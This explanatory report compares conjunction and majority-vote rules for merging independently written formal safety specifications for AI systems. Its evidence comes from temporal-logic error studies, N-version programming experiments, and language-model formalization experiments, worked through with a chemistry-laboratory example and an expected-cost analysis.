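# Merging independently written AI safety specifications: requiring all of them or taking a majority vote

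## What does it mean to merge several safety specifications into one?

A formal specification is a mathematical statement that sorts every possible behaviour of a system into allowed and forbidden. Engineers write them for aircraft controllers, medical devices and microprocessors, so that a computer can prove that a design satisfies them. Some AI safety researchers want to do the same for capable AI systems, but people who write specifications make mistakes. When specifying what a laboratory robot may do, for example, they might overlook a danger or forbid something harmless. One remedy is to have several people write specifications independently, in the hope that one catches what another missed. The AI system still needs a single objective, so somebody has to decide what happens where the specifications disagree. The two obvious options are to allow only behaviour that every specification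 allows, or to allow whatever a majority of them allows.

"Behaviour" here means a whole course of events, from the system's first step to its last. Computer scientists also call it a trace. If the state of a laboratory at each step records whether a vessel leaks, whether an alarm sounds and whether the vessel is sealed, then a behaviour is a long list of such states, one after another, and a specification picks out some of the lists. Nobody can write the lists out, since there are usually infinitely many. Authors therefore use a compact language, often temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step". The formula

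G (leak → (X alarm ∧ F sealed))

reads: "At every step, if there is a leak, then the alarm sounds at the next step, and now or at some later step the vessel is sealed." A behaviour with a leak at step 40, an alarm at step 41 and a sealed vessel at step 300 belongs to the allowed set. Move the alarm to step 42 and it does not. What the formula leaves unmentioned, it allows. A behaviour in which nothing ever leaks and the building burns down satisfies it perfectly.

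### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for using specifications on advanced AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification, written in the terms of the world model, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it fails to. The paper uses "safety" for the most important requirements on correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. This is broader than the usage in the older literature on formal methods, where a safety property requires only that some bad thing never happens.

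*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the plan, stresses that the AI system's outputs must pass through the three components before they can affect the world. The post recommends the method for domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and concedes that a formal definition of safety for chatbots seems out of reach. Some critics object that nobody can write good enough specifications. The post replies that specification writers need not capture everything people want. They can mark which states the system may and may not enter in one particular setting, use narrow AI tools to look for gaps and contradictions, and keep the text open for different people to audit.

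The audit matters because the verifier cannot make up for a poor specification. It only checks conformity to the specification, so it cannot catch what the specification omits. The world model also limits what the specifications can cover. If the model has no variable for the shelf on which a bottle stands, no author can write a rule about shelves, and no method of merging can add one.

From the start, the plan's definition of a guaranteed-safe system has allowed a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that adequate specifications are hard to formulate, so using more than one may be desirable. They also expect AI systems to help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. The definition leaves open which of the two should then prevail.

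The formal appendix does not settle this either, because it contains no rule for merging several specifications into one. In the appendix, a policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions based on everything it has observed and done. A world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what comes next for each state and action. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, which includes only one specification, is a guaranteed-safe system if the number lies in some permissible range.

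The wording of the main definition supports two readings. Satisfying a *set* of specifications ordinarily means satisfying each of them, which is the strict rule. A *distribution* over specifications suggests weighing them instead. If five specifications each have a probability of one fifth, a behaviour that three of them allow has a total weight of three fifths. Allowing only behaviours with more than half the weight is then a majority vote.

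Merging the sets of allowed behaviours can also give a different guarantee from merging the verifier's probabilities. Let ψ be the probability that the system's behaviour falls within the allowed set, and suppose the verifier shows that ψ is at least 0.99 for each of five specifications. The probability of meeting all five at once can still be as low as 0.95, because the system may violate different specifications on different occasions. Reporting the lowest of the five numbers, 0.99, as the guarantee for all five could therefore overstate how likely the system is to follow every rule. It is safer to merge the sets first and have the verifier compute a probability for the merged set.

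The programme closest to the plan is Safeguarded AI, at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple launched it and now advises. It began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027, with £59 million in backing according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA (2025) explained in November of that year that it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it now expected many of the AI capabilities the phase was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from that phase into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international consensus on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which powerful AI reaches the world only through a verifier, has become less likely. For now the programme is prioritising cybersecurity,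 where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million.

Specifications matter more in the revised programme. Ammann argues that as proof search grows in scale, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these carefully. The planned tools would merge edits to a formal model much as programmers merge edits to a shared file. When two edits conflict, the tool should identify the constraint that the conflict violates. This would show where authors disagree but would not resolve the disagreement. The thesis gives no rule, whether by veto or by vote, for combining specifications that several people have written independently for the same purpose.

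The other components are unfinished too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws, one kind of world model with formal guarantees, are still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and cites early results as signs that this is feasible. A merged specification for open-ended settings would therefore currently lack much of what it needs to be usable. A single laboratory is a more modest case, and Ammann's list of possible applications includes monitoring bioreactors and planning research.

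### Errors against a common intent

An author can make two kinds of mistake in a specification. Let T be the set of behaviours that she would accept if she could look at each of them, and A the set that her specification allows. A *permissive error* is a behaviour in A but outside T, which the specification allows but she would call harmful. A *restrictive error* is a behaviour in T but outside A, which the specification forbids but she would call acceptable. Since a formula allows whatever it doesn't mention, forgetting to mention a danger usually produces a permissive error. Restrictive errors tend to come from prohibitions that are broader than the danger they are meant to prevent.

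Some authors commit restrictive errors on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example from biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect a human, one could reject any virus with a protein that would help it through the membrane of a human cell. This test avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. An author may find that tradeoff acceptable. It is harder to judge whether the combined restrictions are acceptable when five authors have each made such a tradeoff without knowing about the others.

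Both definitions compare a specification with what its author meant. We can speak of errors across a group of specifications only if their authors mean the same thing, so that a single T applies to all of them. This is the case when five engineers try to translate the same brief into logic. Where their specifications differ, at least one engineer has made a mistake, and the merging rule is a way to correct such mistakes.

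Merging is a different problem when the authors want different things. Suppose a laboratory's owner writes one specification and the neighbours write another, which forbids storing more than ten litres of solvent. The owner may find the limit absurd, but the neighbours intended it, and there is no common T against which it could be an error. A veto or a vote then distributes power between the parties, which is the subject of social choice and bargaining theory. Ammann treats this as a separate research strand, on how groups of stakeholders can deliberate over acceptable risks and how to aggregate their preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want collective deliberation to set the risk criteria that a specification encodes. This report compares merging rules for authors who share an intent but make errors in stating it.

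In practice, the line between an error and a difference of judgement is not always sharp. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is a vague word with contested edge cases, and they offer a formal definition as a starting point. On that definition, an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default level of well-being, while an alternative event would have brought about a better outcome. Whoever builds the model has to supply the default. One author may choose a worker who breathes no solvent vapour, and another a worker who breathes the small amount usual in laboratories. Their specifications will then disagree, even though both authors accept the same brief and the same definition. A fuller brief would remove some of these cases. The rest are differences of judgement, but a merging rule will still treat them as errors.

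### Three rules on sets

Suppose n authors each write a specification, and the i-th specification allows the set of behaviours Aᵢ. *Conjunction* allows a behaviour only if every specification allows it, so the merged set is the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ and each author has a veto. The *majority rule* allows a behaviour if more than half of the specifications allow it. Both are cases of the k-of-n *threshold rule*, which allows a behaviour if at least k specifications allow it. Conjunction is k = n, and the majority rule with five authors is k = 3. With an even number of authors, a tie is not a majority, so the behaviour stays forbidden.

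Requiring all the specifications or taking a majority vote gives another set of behaviours, and so another specification that a verifier can check. In temporal logic, requiring all of them means joining the authors' formulas with "and". A majority of five needs a longer formula, which joins the formulas in each of the ten possible groups of three with "and", then joins the ten results with "or".

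The sets lie inside one another. Whatever five specifications allow, four allow, and whatever four allow, three allow. Raising k can therefore only take behaviours away, harmful and acceptable ones alike. How many authors must make the same mistake before it survives the merging follows directly:

- A permissive error survives if at least k specifications contain it.
- A restrictive error survives if at least n − k + 1 specifications contain it.

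A merging rule determines how many of the n authors must make the same permissive error for it to survive the merge, and how many must make the same restrictive error. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Under conjunction with five authors, a permissive error survives only if all five make it, while a single author's restrictive error is enough to forbid an acceptable act. Under the majority rule with five authors, both numbers are three. The number of *shared errors*, where several authors make the same error despite working without contact, is therefore what matters.

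### Five authors and a chemistry laboratory

For example, an AI system might plan the work of an automated chemistry laboratory, deciding which robot arm handles which flask, what to heat and for how long, and where each bottle goes at the end of the day. A full day's work counts as one behaviour. Five authors separately write specifications for the system from the same brief: nobody gets hurt, nothing catches fire, nothing toxic escapes, and within those limits the chemistry gets done.

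Author 1 covers heating, ventilation and spills thoroughly but leaves out storage. Her specification therefore allows a day that ends with concentrated nitric acid on the same shelf as acetone, and the two can react violently if the bottles leak. She would have called that day harmful if anyone had shown it to her. Author 2 worries about vapours mixing in the air and writes G ¬(open₁ ∧ open₂), which means that flask 1 and flask 2 are never open at the same time. He has forgotten that pouring from one flask into another requires both to be open, which is routine under a fume hood. The other three authors handle both points correctly.

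Conjunction forbids the bad shelf because four authors object to it, though one objection would have been enough. It also forbids pouring, only because Author 2 objects. A few more prohibitions like that could leave no workable plan. The majority rule corrects both mistakes by forbidding the bad shelf, which only one specification allows, and permitting pouring, which four allow.

The example so far favors the majority rule, which makes it look plainly better. Suppose one detail were different and four authors forgot about storage, perhaps because the brief focused on experiments and never mentioned the cupboards. Only one author remembers to require that acid and solvent be kept apart. The table shows the verdicts for both versions of the example and for an ordinary day, when the system stirs one open flask under the hood and returns every bottle to its place.

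| The day's work | In truth | Specifications that allow it | Conjunction (5 of 5) | 4 of 5 | Majority (3 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring one open flask, correct storage | acceptable | 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Pouring between two open flasks, correct storage | acceptable | 4 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Acid beside acetone; one author forgot storage | harmful | 1 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
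| Acid beside acetone; four authors forgot storage | harmful | 4 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The second and last rows have the same count, four in favour and one against, but the lone objector is wrong in the second row and right in the last. A rule that only counts votes must treat both rows the same way, so any threshold that allows pouring also allows the bad shelf. Four authors allow pouring because they considered open flasks and found them harmless, whereas the four who allow the bad shelf never thought about shelves. The count doesn't reflect this difference because a set of allowed behaviours cannot record an abstention, and silence is counted as a vote to allow.

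The choice between requiring all the specifications and taking a majority vote therefore depends on whether people who write them independently forget the same things or different things.

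## Do independent authors make different mistakes?

People often make mistakes when writing temporal logic, and a few of those mistakes recur. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) spent two years studying mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL), the language of the leak formula above. They began after a research talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience pointed out a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. They first questioned 90 students and used their answers as material for later rounds. They then questioned another 57 students, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These last three groups translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

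Participants made the most mistakes when translating English into formulas. Both later groups of students got 47% of their formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the students had error rates of 23% and 24%, and the researchers 15%. The 57 students were told to check only the syntax of their formulas, so engineers with a tool that shows what a formula allows might do better.

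When specifications are merged, it matters whether a wrong formula allows too much or forbids too much. Greenman and colleagues sort mistakes by the misconception behind them, so the table compares typical wrong formulas with the intended ones to show the direction of each mistake. In the table, x U y means that x holds at every step until y does, and that y eventually holds. The last column gives the number of times each mistake occurred among the 57 students (285 formulas), the researchers (58 formulas) and the 11 students (55 formulas).

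| Mistake | Intended | Written | Kind of error | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | G (x → G y) | G (x → y) | permissive | 47 / 7 / 10 |
| Leaving another requirement unsaid | x happens exactly once | x happens, and at some point for the last time | permissive | 30 / 4 / 8 |
| Adding or swapping an operator | x U y | (G x) U y | restrictive | 22 / 1 / 2 |
| Reading the English in another sensible way | F x | ¬x ∧ F x | restrictive | 18 / 1 / 0 |
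| Right condition, wrong time | x three steps from now | x now | both | 11 / 3 / 3 |
| Leaving out "eventually" | F x | x | restrictive | 10 / 0 / 3 |
| Wrong logical connective | x → y | x ∧ y | restrictive | 9 / 2 / 6 |

The first two rows account for at least half of all the labelled mistakes in each group, so most mistakes are probably permissive, although the first row also includes the rarer mistake of adding an "always" that doesn't belong. If the leak formula is missing the G at the front, it covers only the first step of the day, and a leak at step 40 requires neither an alarm nor a seal. Every writing exercise in every round had at least one answer with a missing G. Some students also assumed that a variable keeps its value unless the formula changes it, but in LTL it can take any value that the formula doesn't exclude.

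Whether an error is permissive or restrictive can depend on where it occurs. Dropping "always" from the "if" part of a rule is restrictive because it makes the rule apply to more situations. Restrictive errors can be drastic. A common one was (G red) U ¬red. If the red light is on at the start, this formula requires it to stay on forever and also to go off, which is impossible. Under conjunction, one author who writes this formula rules out every behaviour that begins with the light on.

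Some misconceptions were so common that a vote would have preserved them. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, believed that "x until y" can be true even if y never happens. An author with this belief might write "the fan runs until the air is clean" and expect it to permit a day when the air never clears and the fan never stops, but the formula forbids this. If the 11 students had each written this rule, nine of their specifications might have been too restrictive in the same way. All 11 had taken the same course with the same instructor, which may explain part of the overlap, but two of the researchers also made the mistake.

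Reading someone else's specification is a separate skill. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested it on 62 people, some familiar with formal methods and some not, using signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to the usual operators. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag and decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

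The participants leaned towards approval. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, and people were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment tested readers, so it cannot show how often authors write bad specifications, but it is relevant to the audits that guaranteed-safe designs depend on. An auditor who leans towards approval will miss errors that make a specification too permissive, and if auditors share this tendency, adding more of them will help less than it would if their errors were independent.

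### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have long studied whether separately written programs go wrong in the same places. In *N-version programming*, a technique from the late 1970s, several teams separately write programs from the same requirements. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If three programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

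The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor based on fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not filter out the faults the programs shared. The experimenters then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program.

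Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together much more often than chance would predict, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, where independence would predict 127. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and cause mistakes even among people who work separately. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

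Some advocates of N-version programming objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson respond in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they can find no evidence that the critics tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities used a development process close to the critics' own, tested for independence, and also rejected it. In the original experiment, all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, and a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience shared failures with a student who had none.

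The two researchers claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, which was less than their critics supposed. Their data also show that voting made the system much more reliable. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average trio on 0.004%, about a seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the trio's rate would have been 0.00015% or less, at least 25 times lower than it was.

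The reply also reports that many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. Two specifications can likewise allow the same harmful behaviour for different reasons. One author may forget that acid and acetone must not share a shelf, while another remembers but misplaces a G, so that the rule covers only the first step of the day. A reviewer who compares the texts will see two different mistakes, but a merging rule counts both specifications as allowing acid and acetone to share a shelf in the evening.

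Coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original requirements to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent.

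Using tools from different vendors did little to reduce shared failures. Ron and colleagues could measure the overlap for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and 87 of them failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 measurable pairs from the same system. The errors were concentrated in two of the fifteen conditions, both involving the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost on a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest enclosing circle, which has the two outer points at opposite ends of its diameter. The paper traces many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the requirements. An ambiguity about how to measure an angle did cause failures in two other conditions, but the circle error looks more like a tempting shortcut than a fault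 in the requirements.

Voting helped the agents' programs as well. The average program failed on 387.44 inputs, whereas the average majority vote of three programs failed on 130.99. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs containing the circle error and failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 5,406 would include at least two of those 18. If each of these trios failed 419 times and the rest never did, the average would be 130.96 failures per trio, almost exactly the reported value. If this explanation is right, a majority vote leaves the error fully intact in nearly a third of trios and removes it from the rest.

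The same numbers can illustrate how shared errors affect merged specifications. Suppose the 48 programs were specifications and the 18 shared a permissive error. The majority rule would allow the harmful behaviour in 31% of trios, while conjunction would allow it in only 5%, since all three specifications would have to contain the error. If the 18 shared a restrictive error instead, the majority rule would block an acceptable behaviour in 31% of trios, and conjunction would block it in 77%. The N-version studies did not need to distinguish permissive errors from restrictive ones.

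### Gaps and contradictions

An experiment with language models comes closer to the case of separately written specifications. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had two models formalize the same eligibility criteria from 96 clinical-trial documents. The task covered only numerical limits, such as a minimum age, and the models had to take their variable names from a fixed list. One model, the specifier, wrote the criteria as a logical formula. The other, the implementer, wrote a short program that decides whether a patient is eligible. It received the names of the variables the specifier had used, but not the specifier's limits. A verifier then checked whether the program and the formula always gave the same verdict.

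When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the two versions agreed on only 59.3% of the 91 documents that could be evaluated. Maji divides the disagreements into two kinds. In a *coverage gap*, one version includes a limit that the other lacks, and the two are otherwise compatible. In a *contradiction*, the versions set different limits on the same variable. The table shows the results for all four pairings.

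| Specifier and implementer | Agreement | Coverage gap | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The strongest pairing, in the last row, agreed less often than GPT-4.1-mini did with itself and had the most contradictions of any pairing. This doesn't establish that better models disagree more, because some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. They told the specifier to read the text literally and the implementer to infer what the trial's designers intended, and a more capable implementer might go further in inferring intent. The third row includes one false agreement, where the implementer wrote a program that called the specifier's formula instead of interpreting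 the criteria itself.

Chance also played a part. Maji ran the whole experiment three times and found nearly the same averages each time, but for the strongest pairing, only 51.0% of the documents fell into the same category in all three runs. This is encouraging for voting, because additional specifications can outvote a mistake that appears in only some runs. They can't outvote a misreading that appears in every run, because they will contain it too.

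Agreement fell steeply as the criteria grew more complex. Two runs of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 78.6% of documents with one to three limits, 52.8% of those with four to seven, and 15.4% of those with eight or more. The first two figures are roughly what we would expect if each limit had an 89% chance of matching across runs. The third is lower than that, but it comes from only 13 documents. A specification for a chemistry laboratory would need far more than eight clauses. If clauses matched at a similar rate, two independent authors would almost never agree on all of them, so the merging rule would have to resolve disagreements in practically every specification.

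Gaps and contradictions call for different merging rules. Suppose a trial accepts only adults with healthy kidneys, and only one of five authors includes the kidney requirement. Conjunction keeps the requirement and the majority rule drops it, as with the acid shelf that only one author ruled out. Whenever some authors leave out a correct requirement that another includes, conjunction keeps it.

Contradictions can make conjunction fail altogether. For one of the trials, one model required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. No patient meets both conditions, so their conjunction admits nobody. If four of five authors wrote "at least 18" and the fifth wrote "under 18", the majority rule would discard the reversed limit, but conjunction would still admit nobody.

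Many contradictions are milder than this. Maji also counts "over 18" against "18 or over", where conjunction excludes only patients who are exactly 18. The contradiction rates in the table therefore overstate how often conjunction would leave nothing that satisfies every specification, though an automatic check for joint satisfiability could identify those cases. A gap does not always favour conjunction, because an implementer may have invented the extra requirement. One implementer required that a patient's age not exceed a life expectancy figure, which nothing in the extracted criteria supported. Conjunction would keep that requirement as well as the one about kidneys.

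The experiment has no answer key, so nobody can say which version was right when the models disagreed, or whether they shared a misreading when they agreed. It also compares specifications only in pairs. A majority of two is two, so taking a majority vote is the same as requiring both specifications, and only experiments with at least three authors could show which rule does better.

### What independent authors still share

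In an N-version experiment, the programmers all work from the same requirements. Those requirements define what counts as a failure, so an error in them is never counted as a failure. Similarly, people who write separate specifications all work from the same brief, list of hazards and world model. If a danger is missing from this material, every author is likely to leave it out. If all five authors in the laboratory example had forgotten about storage, both conjunction and the majority rule would have allowed the acid beside the acetone, however carefully the organisers had kept the authors apart.

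There is little direct evidence on how much the common source contributes. The Shape of Code notes that people often blame shared requirements for common mistakes in N-version programming, but its author knows of no published study of the question. The LTL study offers a hint. It used the phrase "Blue will turn on" to include a light that is already on, but some students reasonably took it to mean a light that is off and then comes on. Such alternative readings led to 18 wrong answers among the 57 students. After Greenman and colleagues reworded the questions, they led to one among the researchers and none among the last group of students. The groups differed in size and training, so the rewording may not explain the whole drop.

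A second hint comes from an earlier version of the clinical-trial experiment, in which both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text. The implementer's program passed verification at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. Maji does not count this as a success, because the two models had no chance to disagree. Similarly, five authors who all turn the same hazard list into logic may agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would be very little evidence that the list is complete.

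A longer brief can prevent omissions and remove ambiguities, but it also leads everyone towards the same solution. Knight and Leveson make this point about an experiment run by their critics, in which the requirements ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. They considered the six resulting programs practically identical in design. A long hazard list might likewise direct every author's attention to the same dangers and away from those it omits.

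Shared omissions are also harder to notice in specifications than in programs. A program has to produce an output for every input, so when its author overlooks a case, the output is often wrong and a test against a reference program exposes it. A specification allows any case its author overlooked, so there is no wrong output for a test to expose. The N-version results may therefore understate the danger of merging specifications by majority.

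A few early projects varied the specifications. Knight and Leveson describe one by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who had two specifications written independently in a formal language, checked them against each other mathematically, and fixed the faults before any programming began, so disagreements led to corrections instead of votes. In another project, Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so they were independent only in syntax. The project still found 21 related faults.

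### Changing the method instead of the author

If people share errors because they approach a problem in the same way, changing the approach might help more than adding people. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, provide some evidence for this from a related task, deciding which of an AI system's answers to trust. Their system, Theoria, rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification, and has language models check the steps one at a time. They compared it with two "holistic" judges, Claude Opus and Codex, which read the whole solution and give it a single confidence score. Each of the three methods certified 105 answers from a set of 185 expert-level problems.

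The methods were about equally accurate but erred on different problems. Theoria and Opus each certified eight wrong answers, only two of which were the same. Their *Jaccard index*, the number of shared errors divided by the number of distinct errors in both lists, was 0.14. But Theoria and Codex shared four errors and had an index of 0.36, the same as the two holistic judges. The overlap table supports the claim for one of the two unlike pairs and contradicts it for the other. Each method made only seven or eight errors, so a small change in the errors would be enough to alter these findings.

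The baseline for these overlaps is the number expected by chance. A method errs only when it certifies a wrong answer, and the system that solved the problems got 30 of the 185 wrong. If each method had picked its errors at random from those 30, any two would have shared about two. Theoria and Opus match this figure, and the other two pairs share about twice as many. That is still much closer to independence than the coding agents were, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

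A second test, with errors planted on purpose, gives less support to the idea that different methods miss different errors. Saldivar and Slivinski put one error into each of 95 proofs and gave them to a step-by-step judge and a holistic judge, both based on GPT-5.5. The step-by-step judge missed five errors and the holistic judge missed 16. Most of the difference came from the 32 hidden premises, of which the step-by-step judge caught 29 and the holistic judge 20. But the holistic judge also missed four of the five errors that the step-by-step judge missed.

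The three methods from the first test also allow a small comparison of merging rules. Requiring all three to certify an answer left 67 certified answers, two of them wrong, while requiring at least two left 109, seven of them wrong. The majority rule therefore certified 37 more correct answers and five more wrong ones. Whether it is the better rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

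These experiments concern answers and proofs, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to specifications, but the idea does apply. One author could work from accident reports, another from the equipment manuals, and a third from a description of an ordinary day that lists what the robot needs to do and forbids everything else. They would then no longer depend on a single hazard list, and a danger missing from one source might appear in another. They would still share the world model and whatever it leaves out.

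## How often does each rule let a hazard through or block a safe act?

Shared errors weaken both rules, though not equally. The baseline for measuring how much is the case where authors err independently. In this case, the hazard is one harmful behaviour, such as the day that ends with acid beside acetone, and the safe act is one acceptable behaviour, such as the day with pouring under the fume hood. Each of n authors has a chance m of missing the hazard, so that her specification allows it, and a chance r of wrongly forbidding the safe act. The baseline does not yet include an AI system that searches for harmful behaviour that the specifications allow.

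With independent errors, the binomial distribution gives the chance of at least k misses, which let the hazard through under a k-of-n rule, and of at least n − k + 1 objections, which block the safe act:

P(hazard gets through) = Σ C(n, j) · mʲ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n

P(safe act blocked) = Σ C(n, j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = n − k + 1, …, n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j authors out of n. Under conjunction, the first sum reduces to mⁿ, because a hazard gets through only if all n authors miss it. The second becomes 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance that at least one author objects to the safe act.

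Suppose five authors each miss the hazard 20% of the time and forbid the safe act 10% of the time. These rates, like all the error rates in the worked examples below, are illustrative, and the resulting percentages are calculated from them.

| Rule | Hazard gets through | Safe act blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One author alone | 20% | 10% |
| Conjunction (5 of 5) | 0.032% | 41% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 8.1% |
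| Majority (3 of 5) | 5.8% | 0.86% |

Requiring all five specifications to permit an act is very effective at stopping hazards, but it blocks safe acts four times as often as a single author's specification does. Requiring only four of the five lets hazards through 21 times as often as requiring all five, but blocks safe acts only a fifth as often. A majority vote lets fewer hazards through than a single specification and also blocks fewer safe acts.

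The last result is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. In the example, eleven authors voting by majority would let the hazard through only 1.2% of the time. The theorem doesn't distinguish between letting a hazard through and blocking a safe act, so it cannot settle whether a usable laboratory justifies letting 5.8% of hazards through.

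Real authors also differ in skill, and each rule is vulnerable to a different kind of author. If one of the five forgets every hazard and the other four keep their 20% rate, conjunction lets a hazard through 0.16% of the time and the majority rule 18%. If one overcautious author instead forbids half of all safe acts, conjunction blocks 67% of them and the majority rule 2.8%.

### Choosing k by cost

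The best threshold depends on how bad each error is and on how common hazards are. Let h be the share of hazards among the behaviours that the merged specification has to judge, H the cost of letting one through, and S the cost of blocking a safe act. Everything then turns on one number:

w = (h · H) / ((1 − h) · S)

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the verdict only on behaviours that exactly k specifications allow. It forbids them all, hazards and safe acts alike, which lowers the expected cost if

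w > ((1 − r)/m)ᵏ · (r/(1 − m))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The right-hand side is the probability that a safe act receives exactly k of n approvals, divided by the same probability for a hazard. At the rates above, it is 0.04 for k = 2, 1.4 for k = 3 and 51 for k = 4. The majority rule has the lowest loss when w is between 0.04 and 1.4, four of five when w is between 1.4 and 51, and conjunction when w is above 51.

If half of all candidate plans were hazardous, w would equal the loss from a missed hazard divided by the loss from a blocked safe act, and conjunction would have the lowest expected loss once that ratio reached 51. If only one plan in a hundred is hazardous, the ratio has to exceed about 5,075. If a blocked pour wastes half an hour, conjunction is then the best rule only when an accident would waste more than roughly 2,500 hours of work, which is more than a working year. A laboratory fire could easily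 waste that much, unlike a broken flask.

This condition also appears in the economics of firms. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) consider a committee whose n members each approve or reject an investment project, and which accepts the project if at least k approve. The members share a goal and differ only in their judgements, as specification authors with a common intent do. The best k rises as the pool of projects gets worse. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and a project picked at random would break even, which corresponds to w = 1.

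They also found that the best k grows with the committee, but more slowly than the committee does. When w is 100, the best threshold is conjunction for five authors, eight for eleven authors, and fourteen for 21. Eight of eleven makes fewer errors of both kinds than five of five, letting through 0.024% of hazards and blocking 1.9% of safe acts. By this calculation, adding authors and no longer requiring all of them to approve can block fewer safe acts without letting more hazards through, but this depends heavily on the authors' errors being independent.

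When hazards are catastrophic, a committee may do best to reject everything, a case that Sah and Stiglitz set aside. A safe act is about 1,845 times as likely as a hazard to win all five authors' approval, so if w exceeds 1,845, even unanimous approval doesn't justify going ahead. An organiser would then need more authors, or better ones, before allowing any act.

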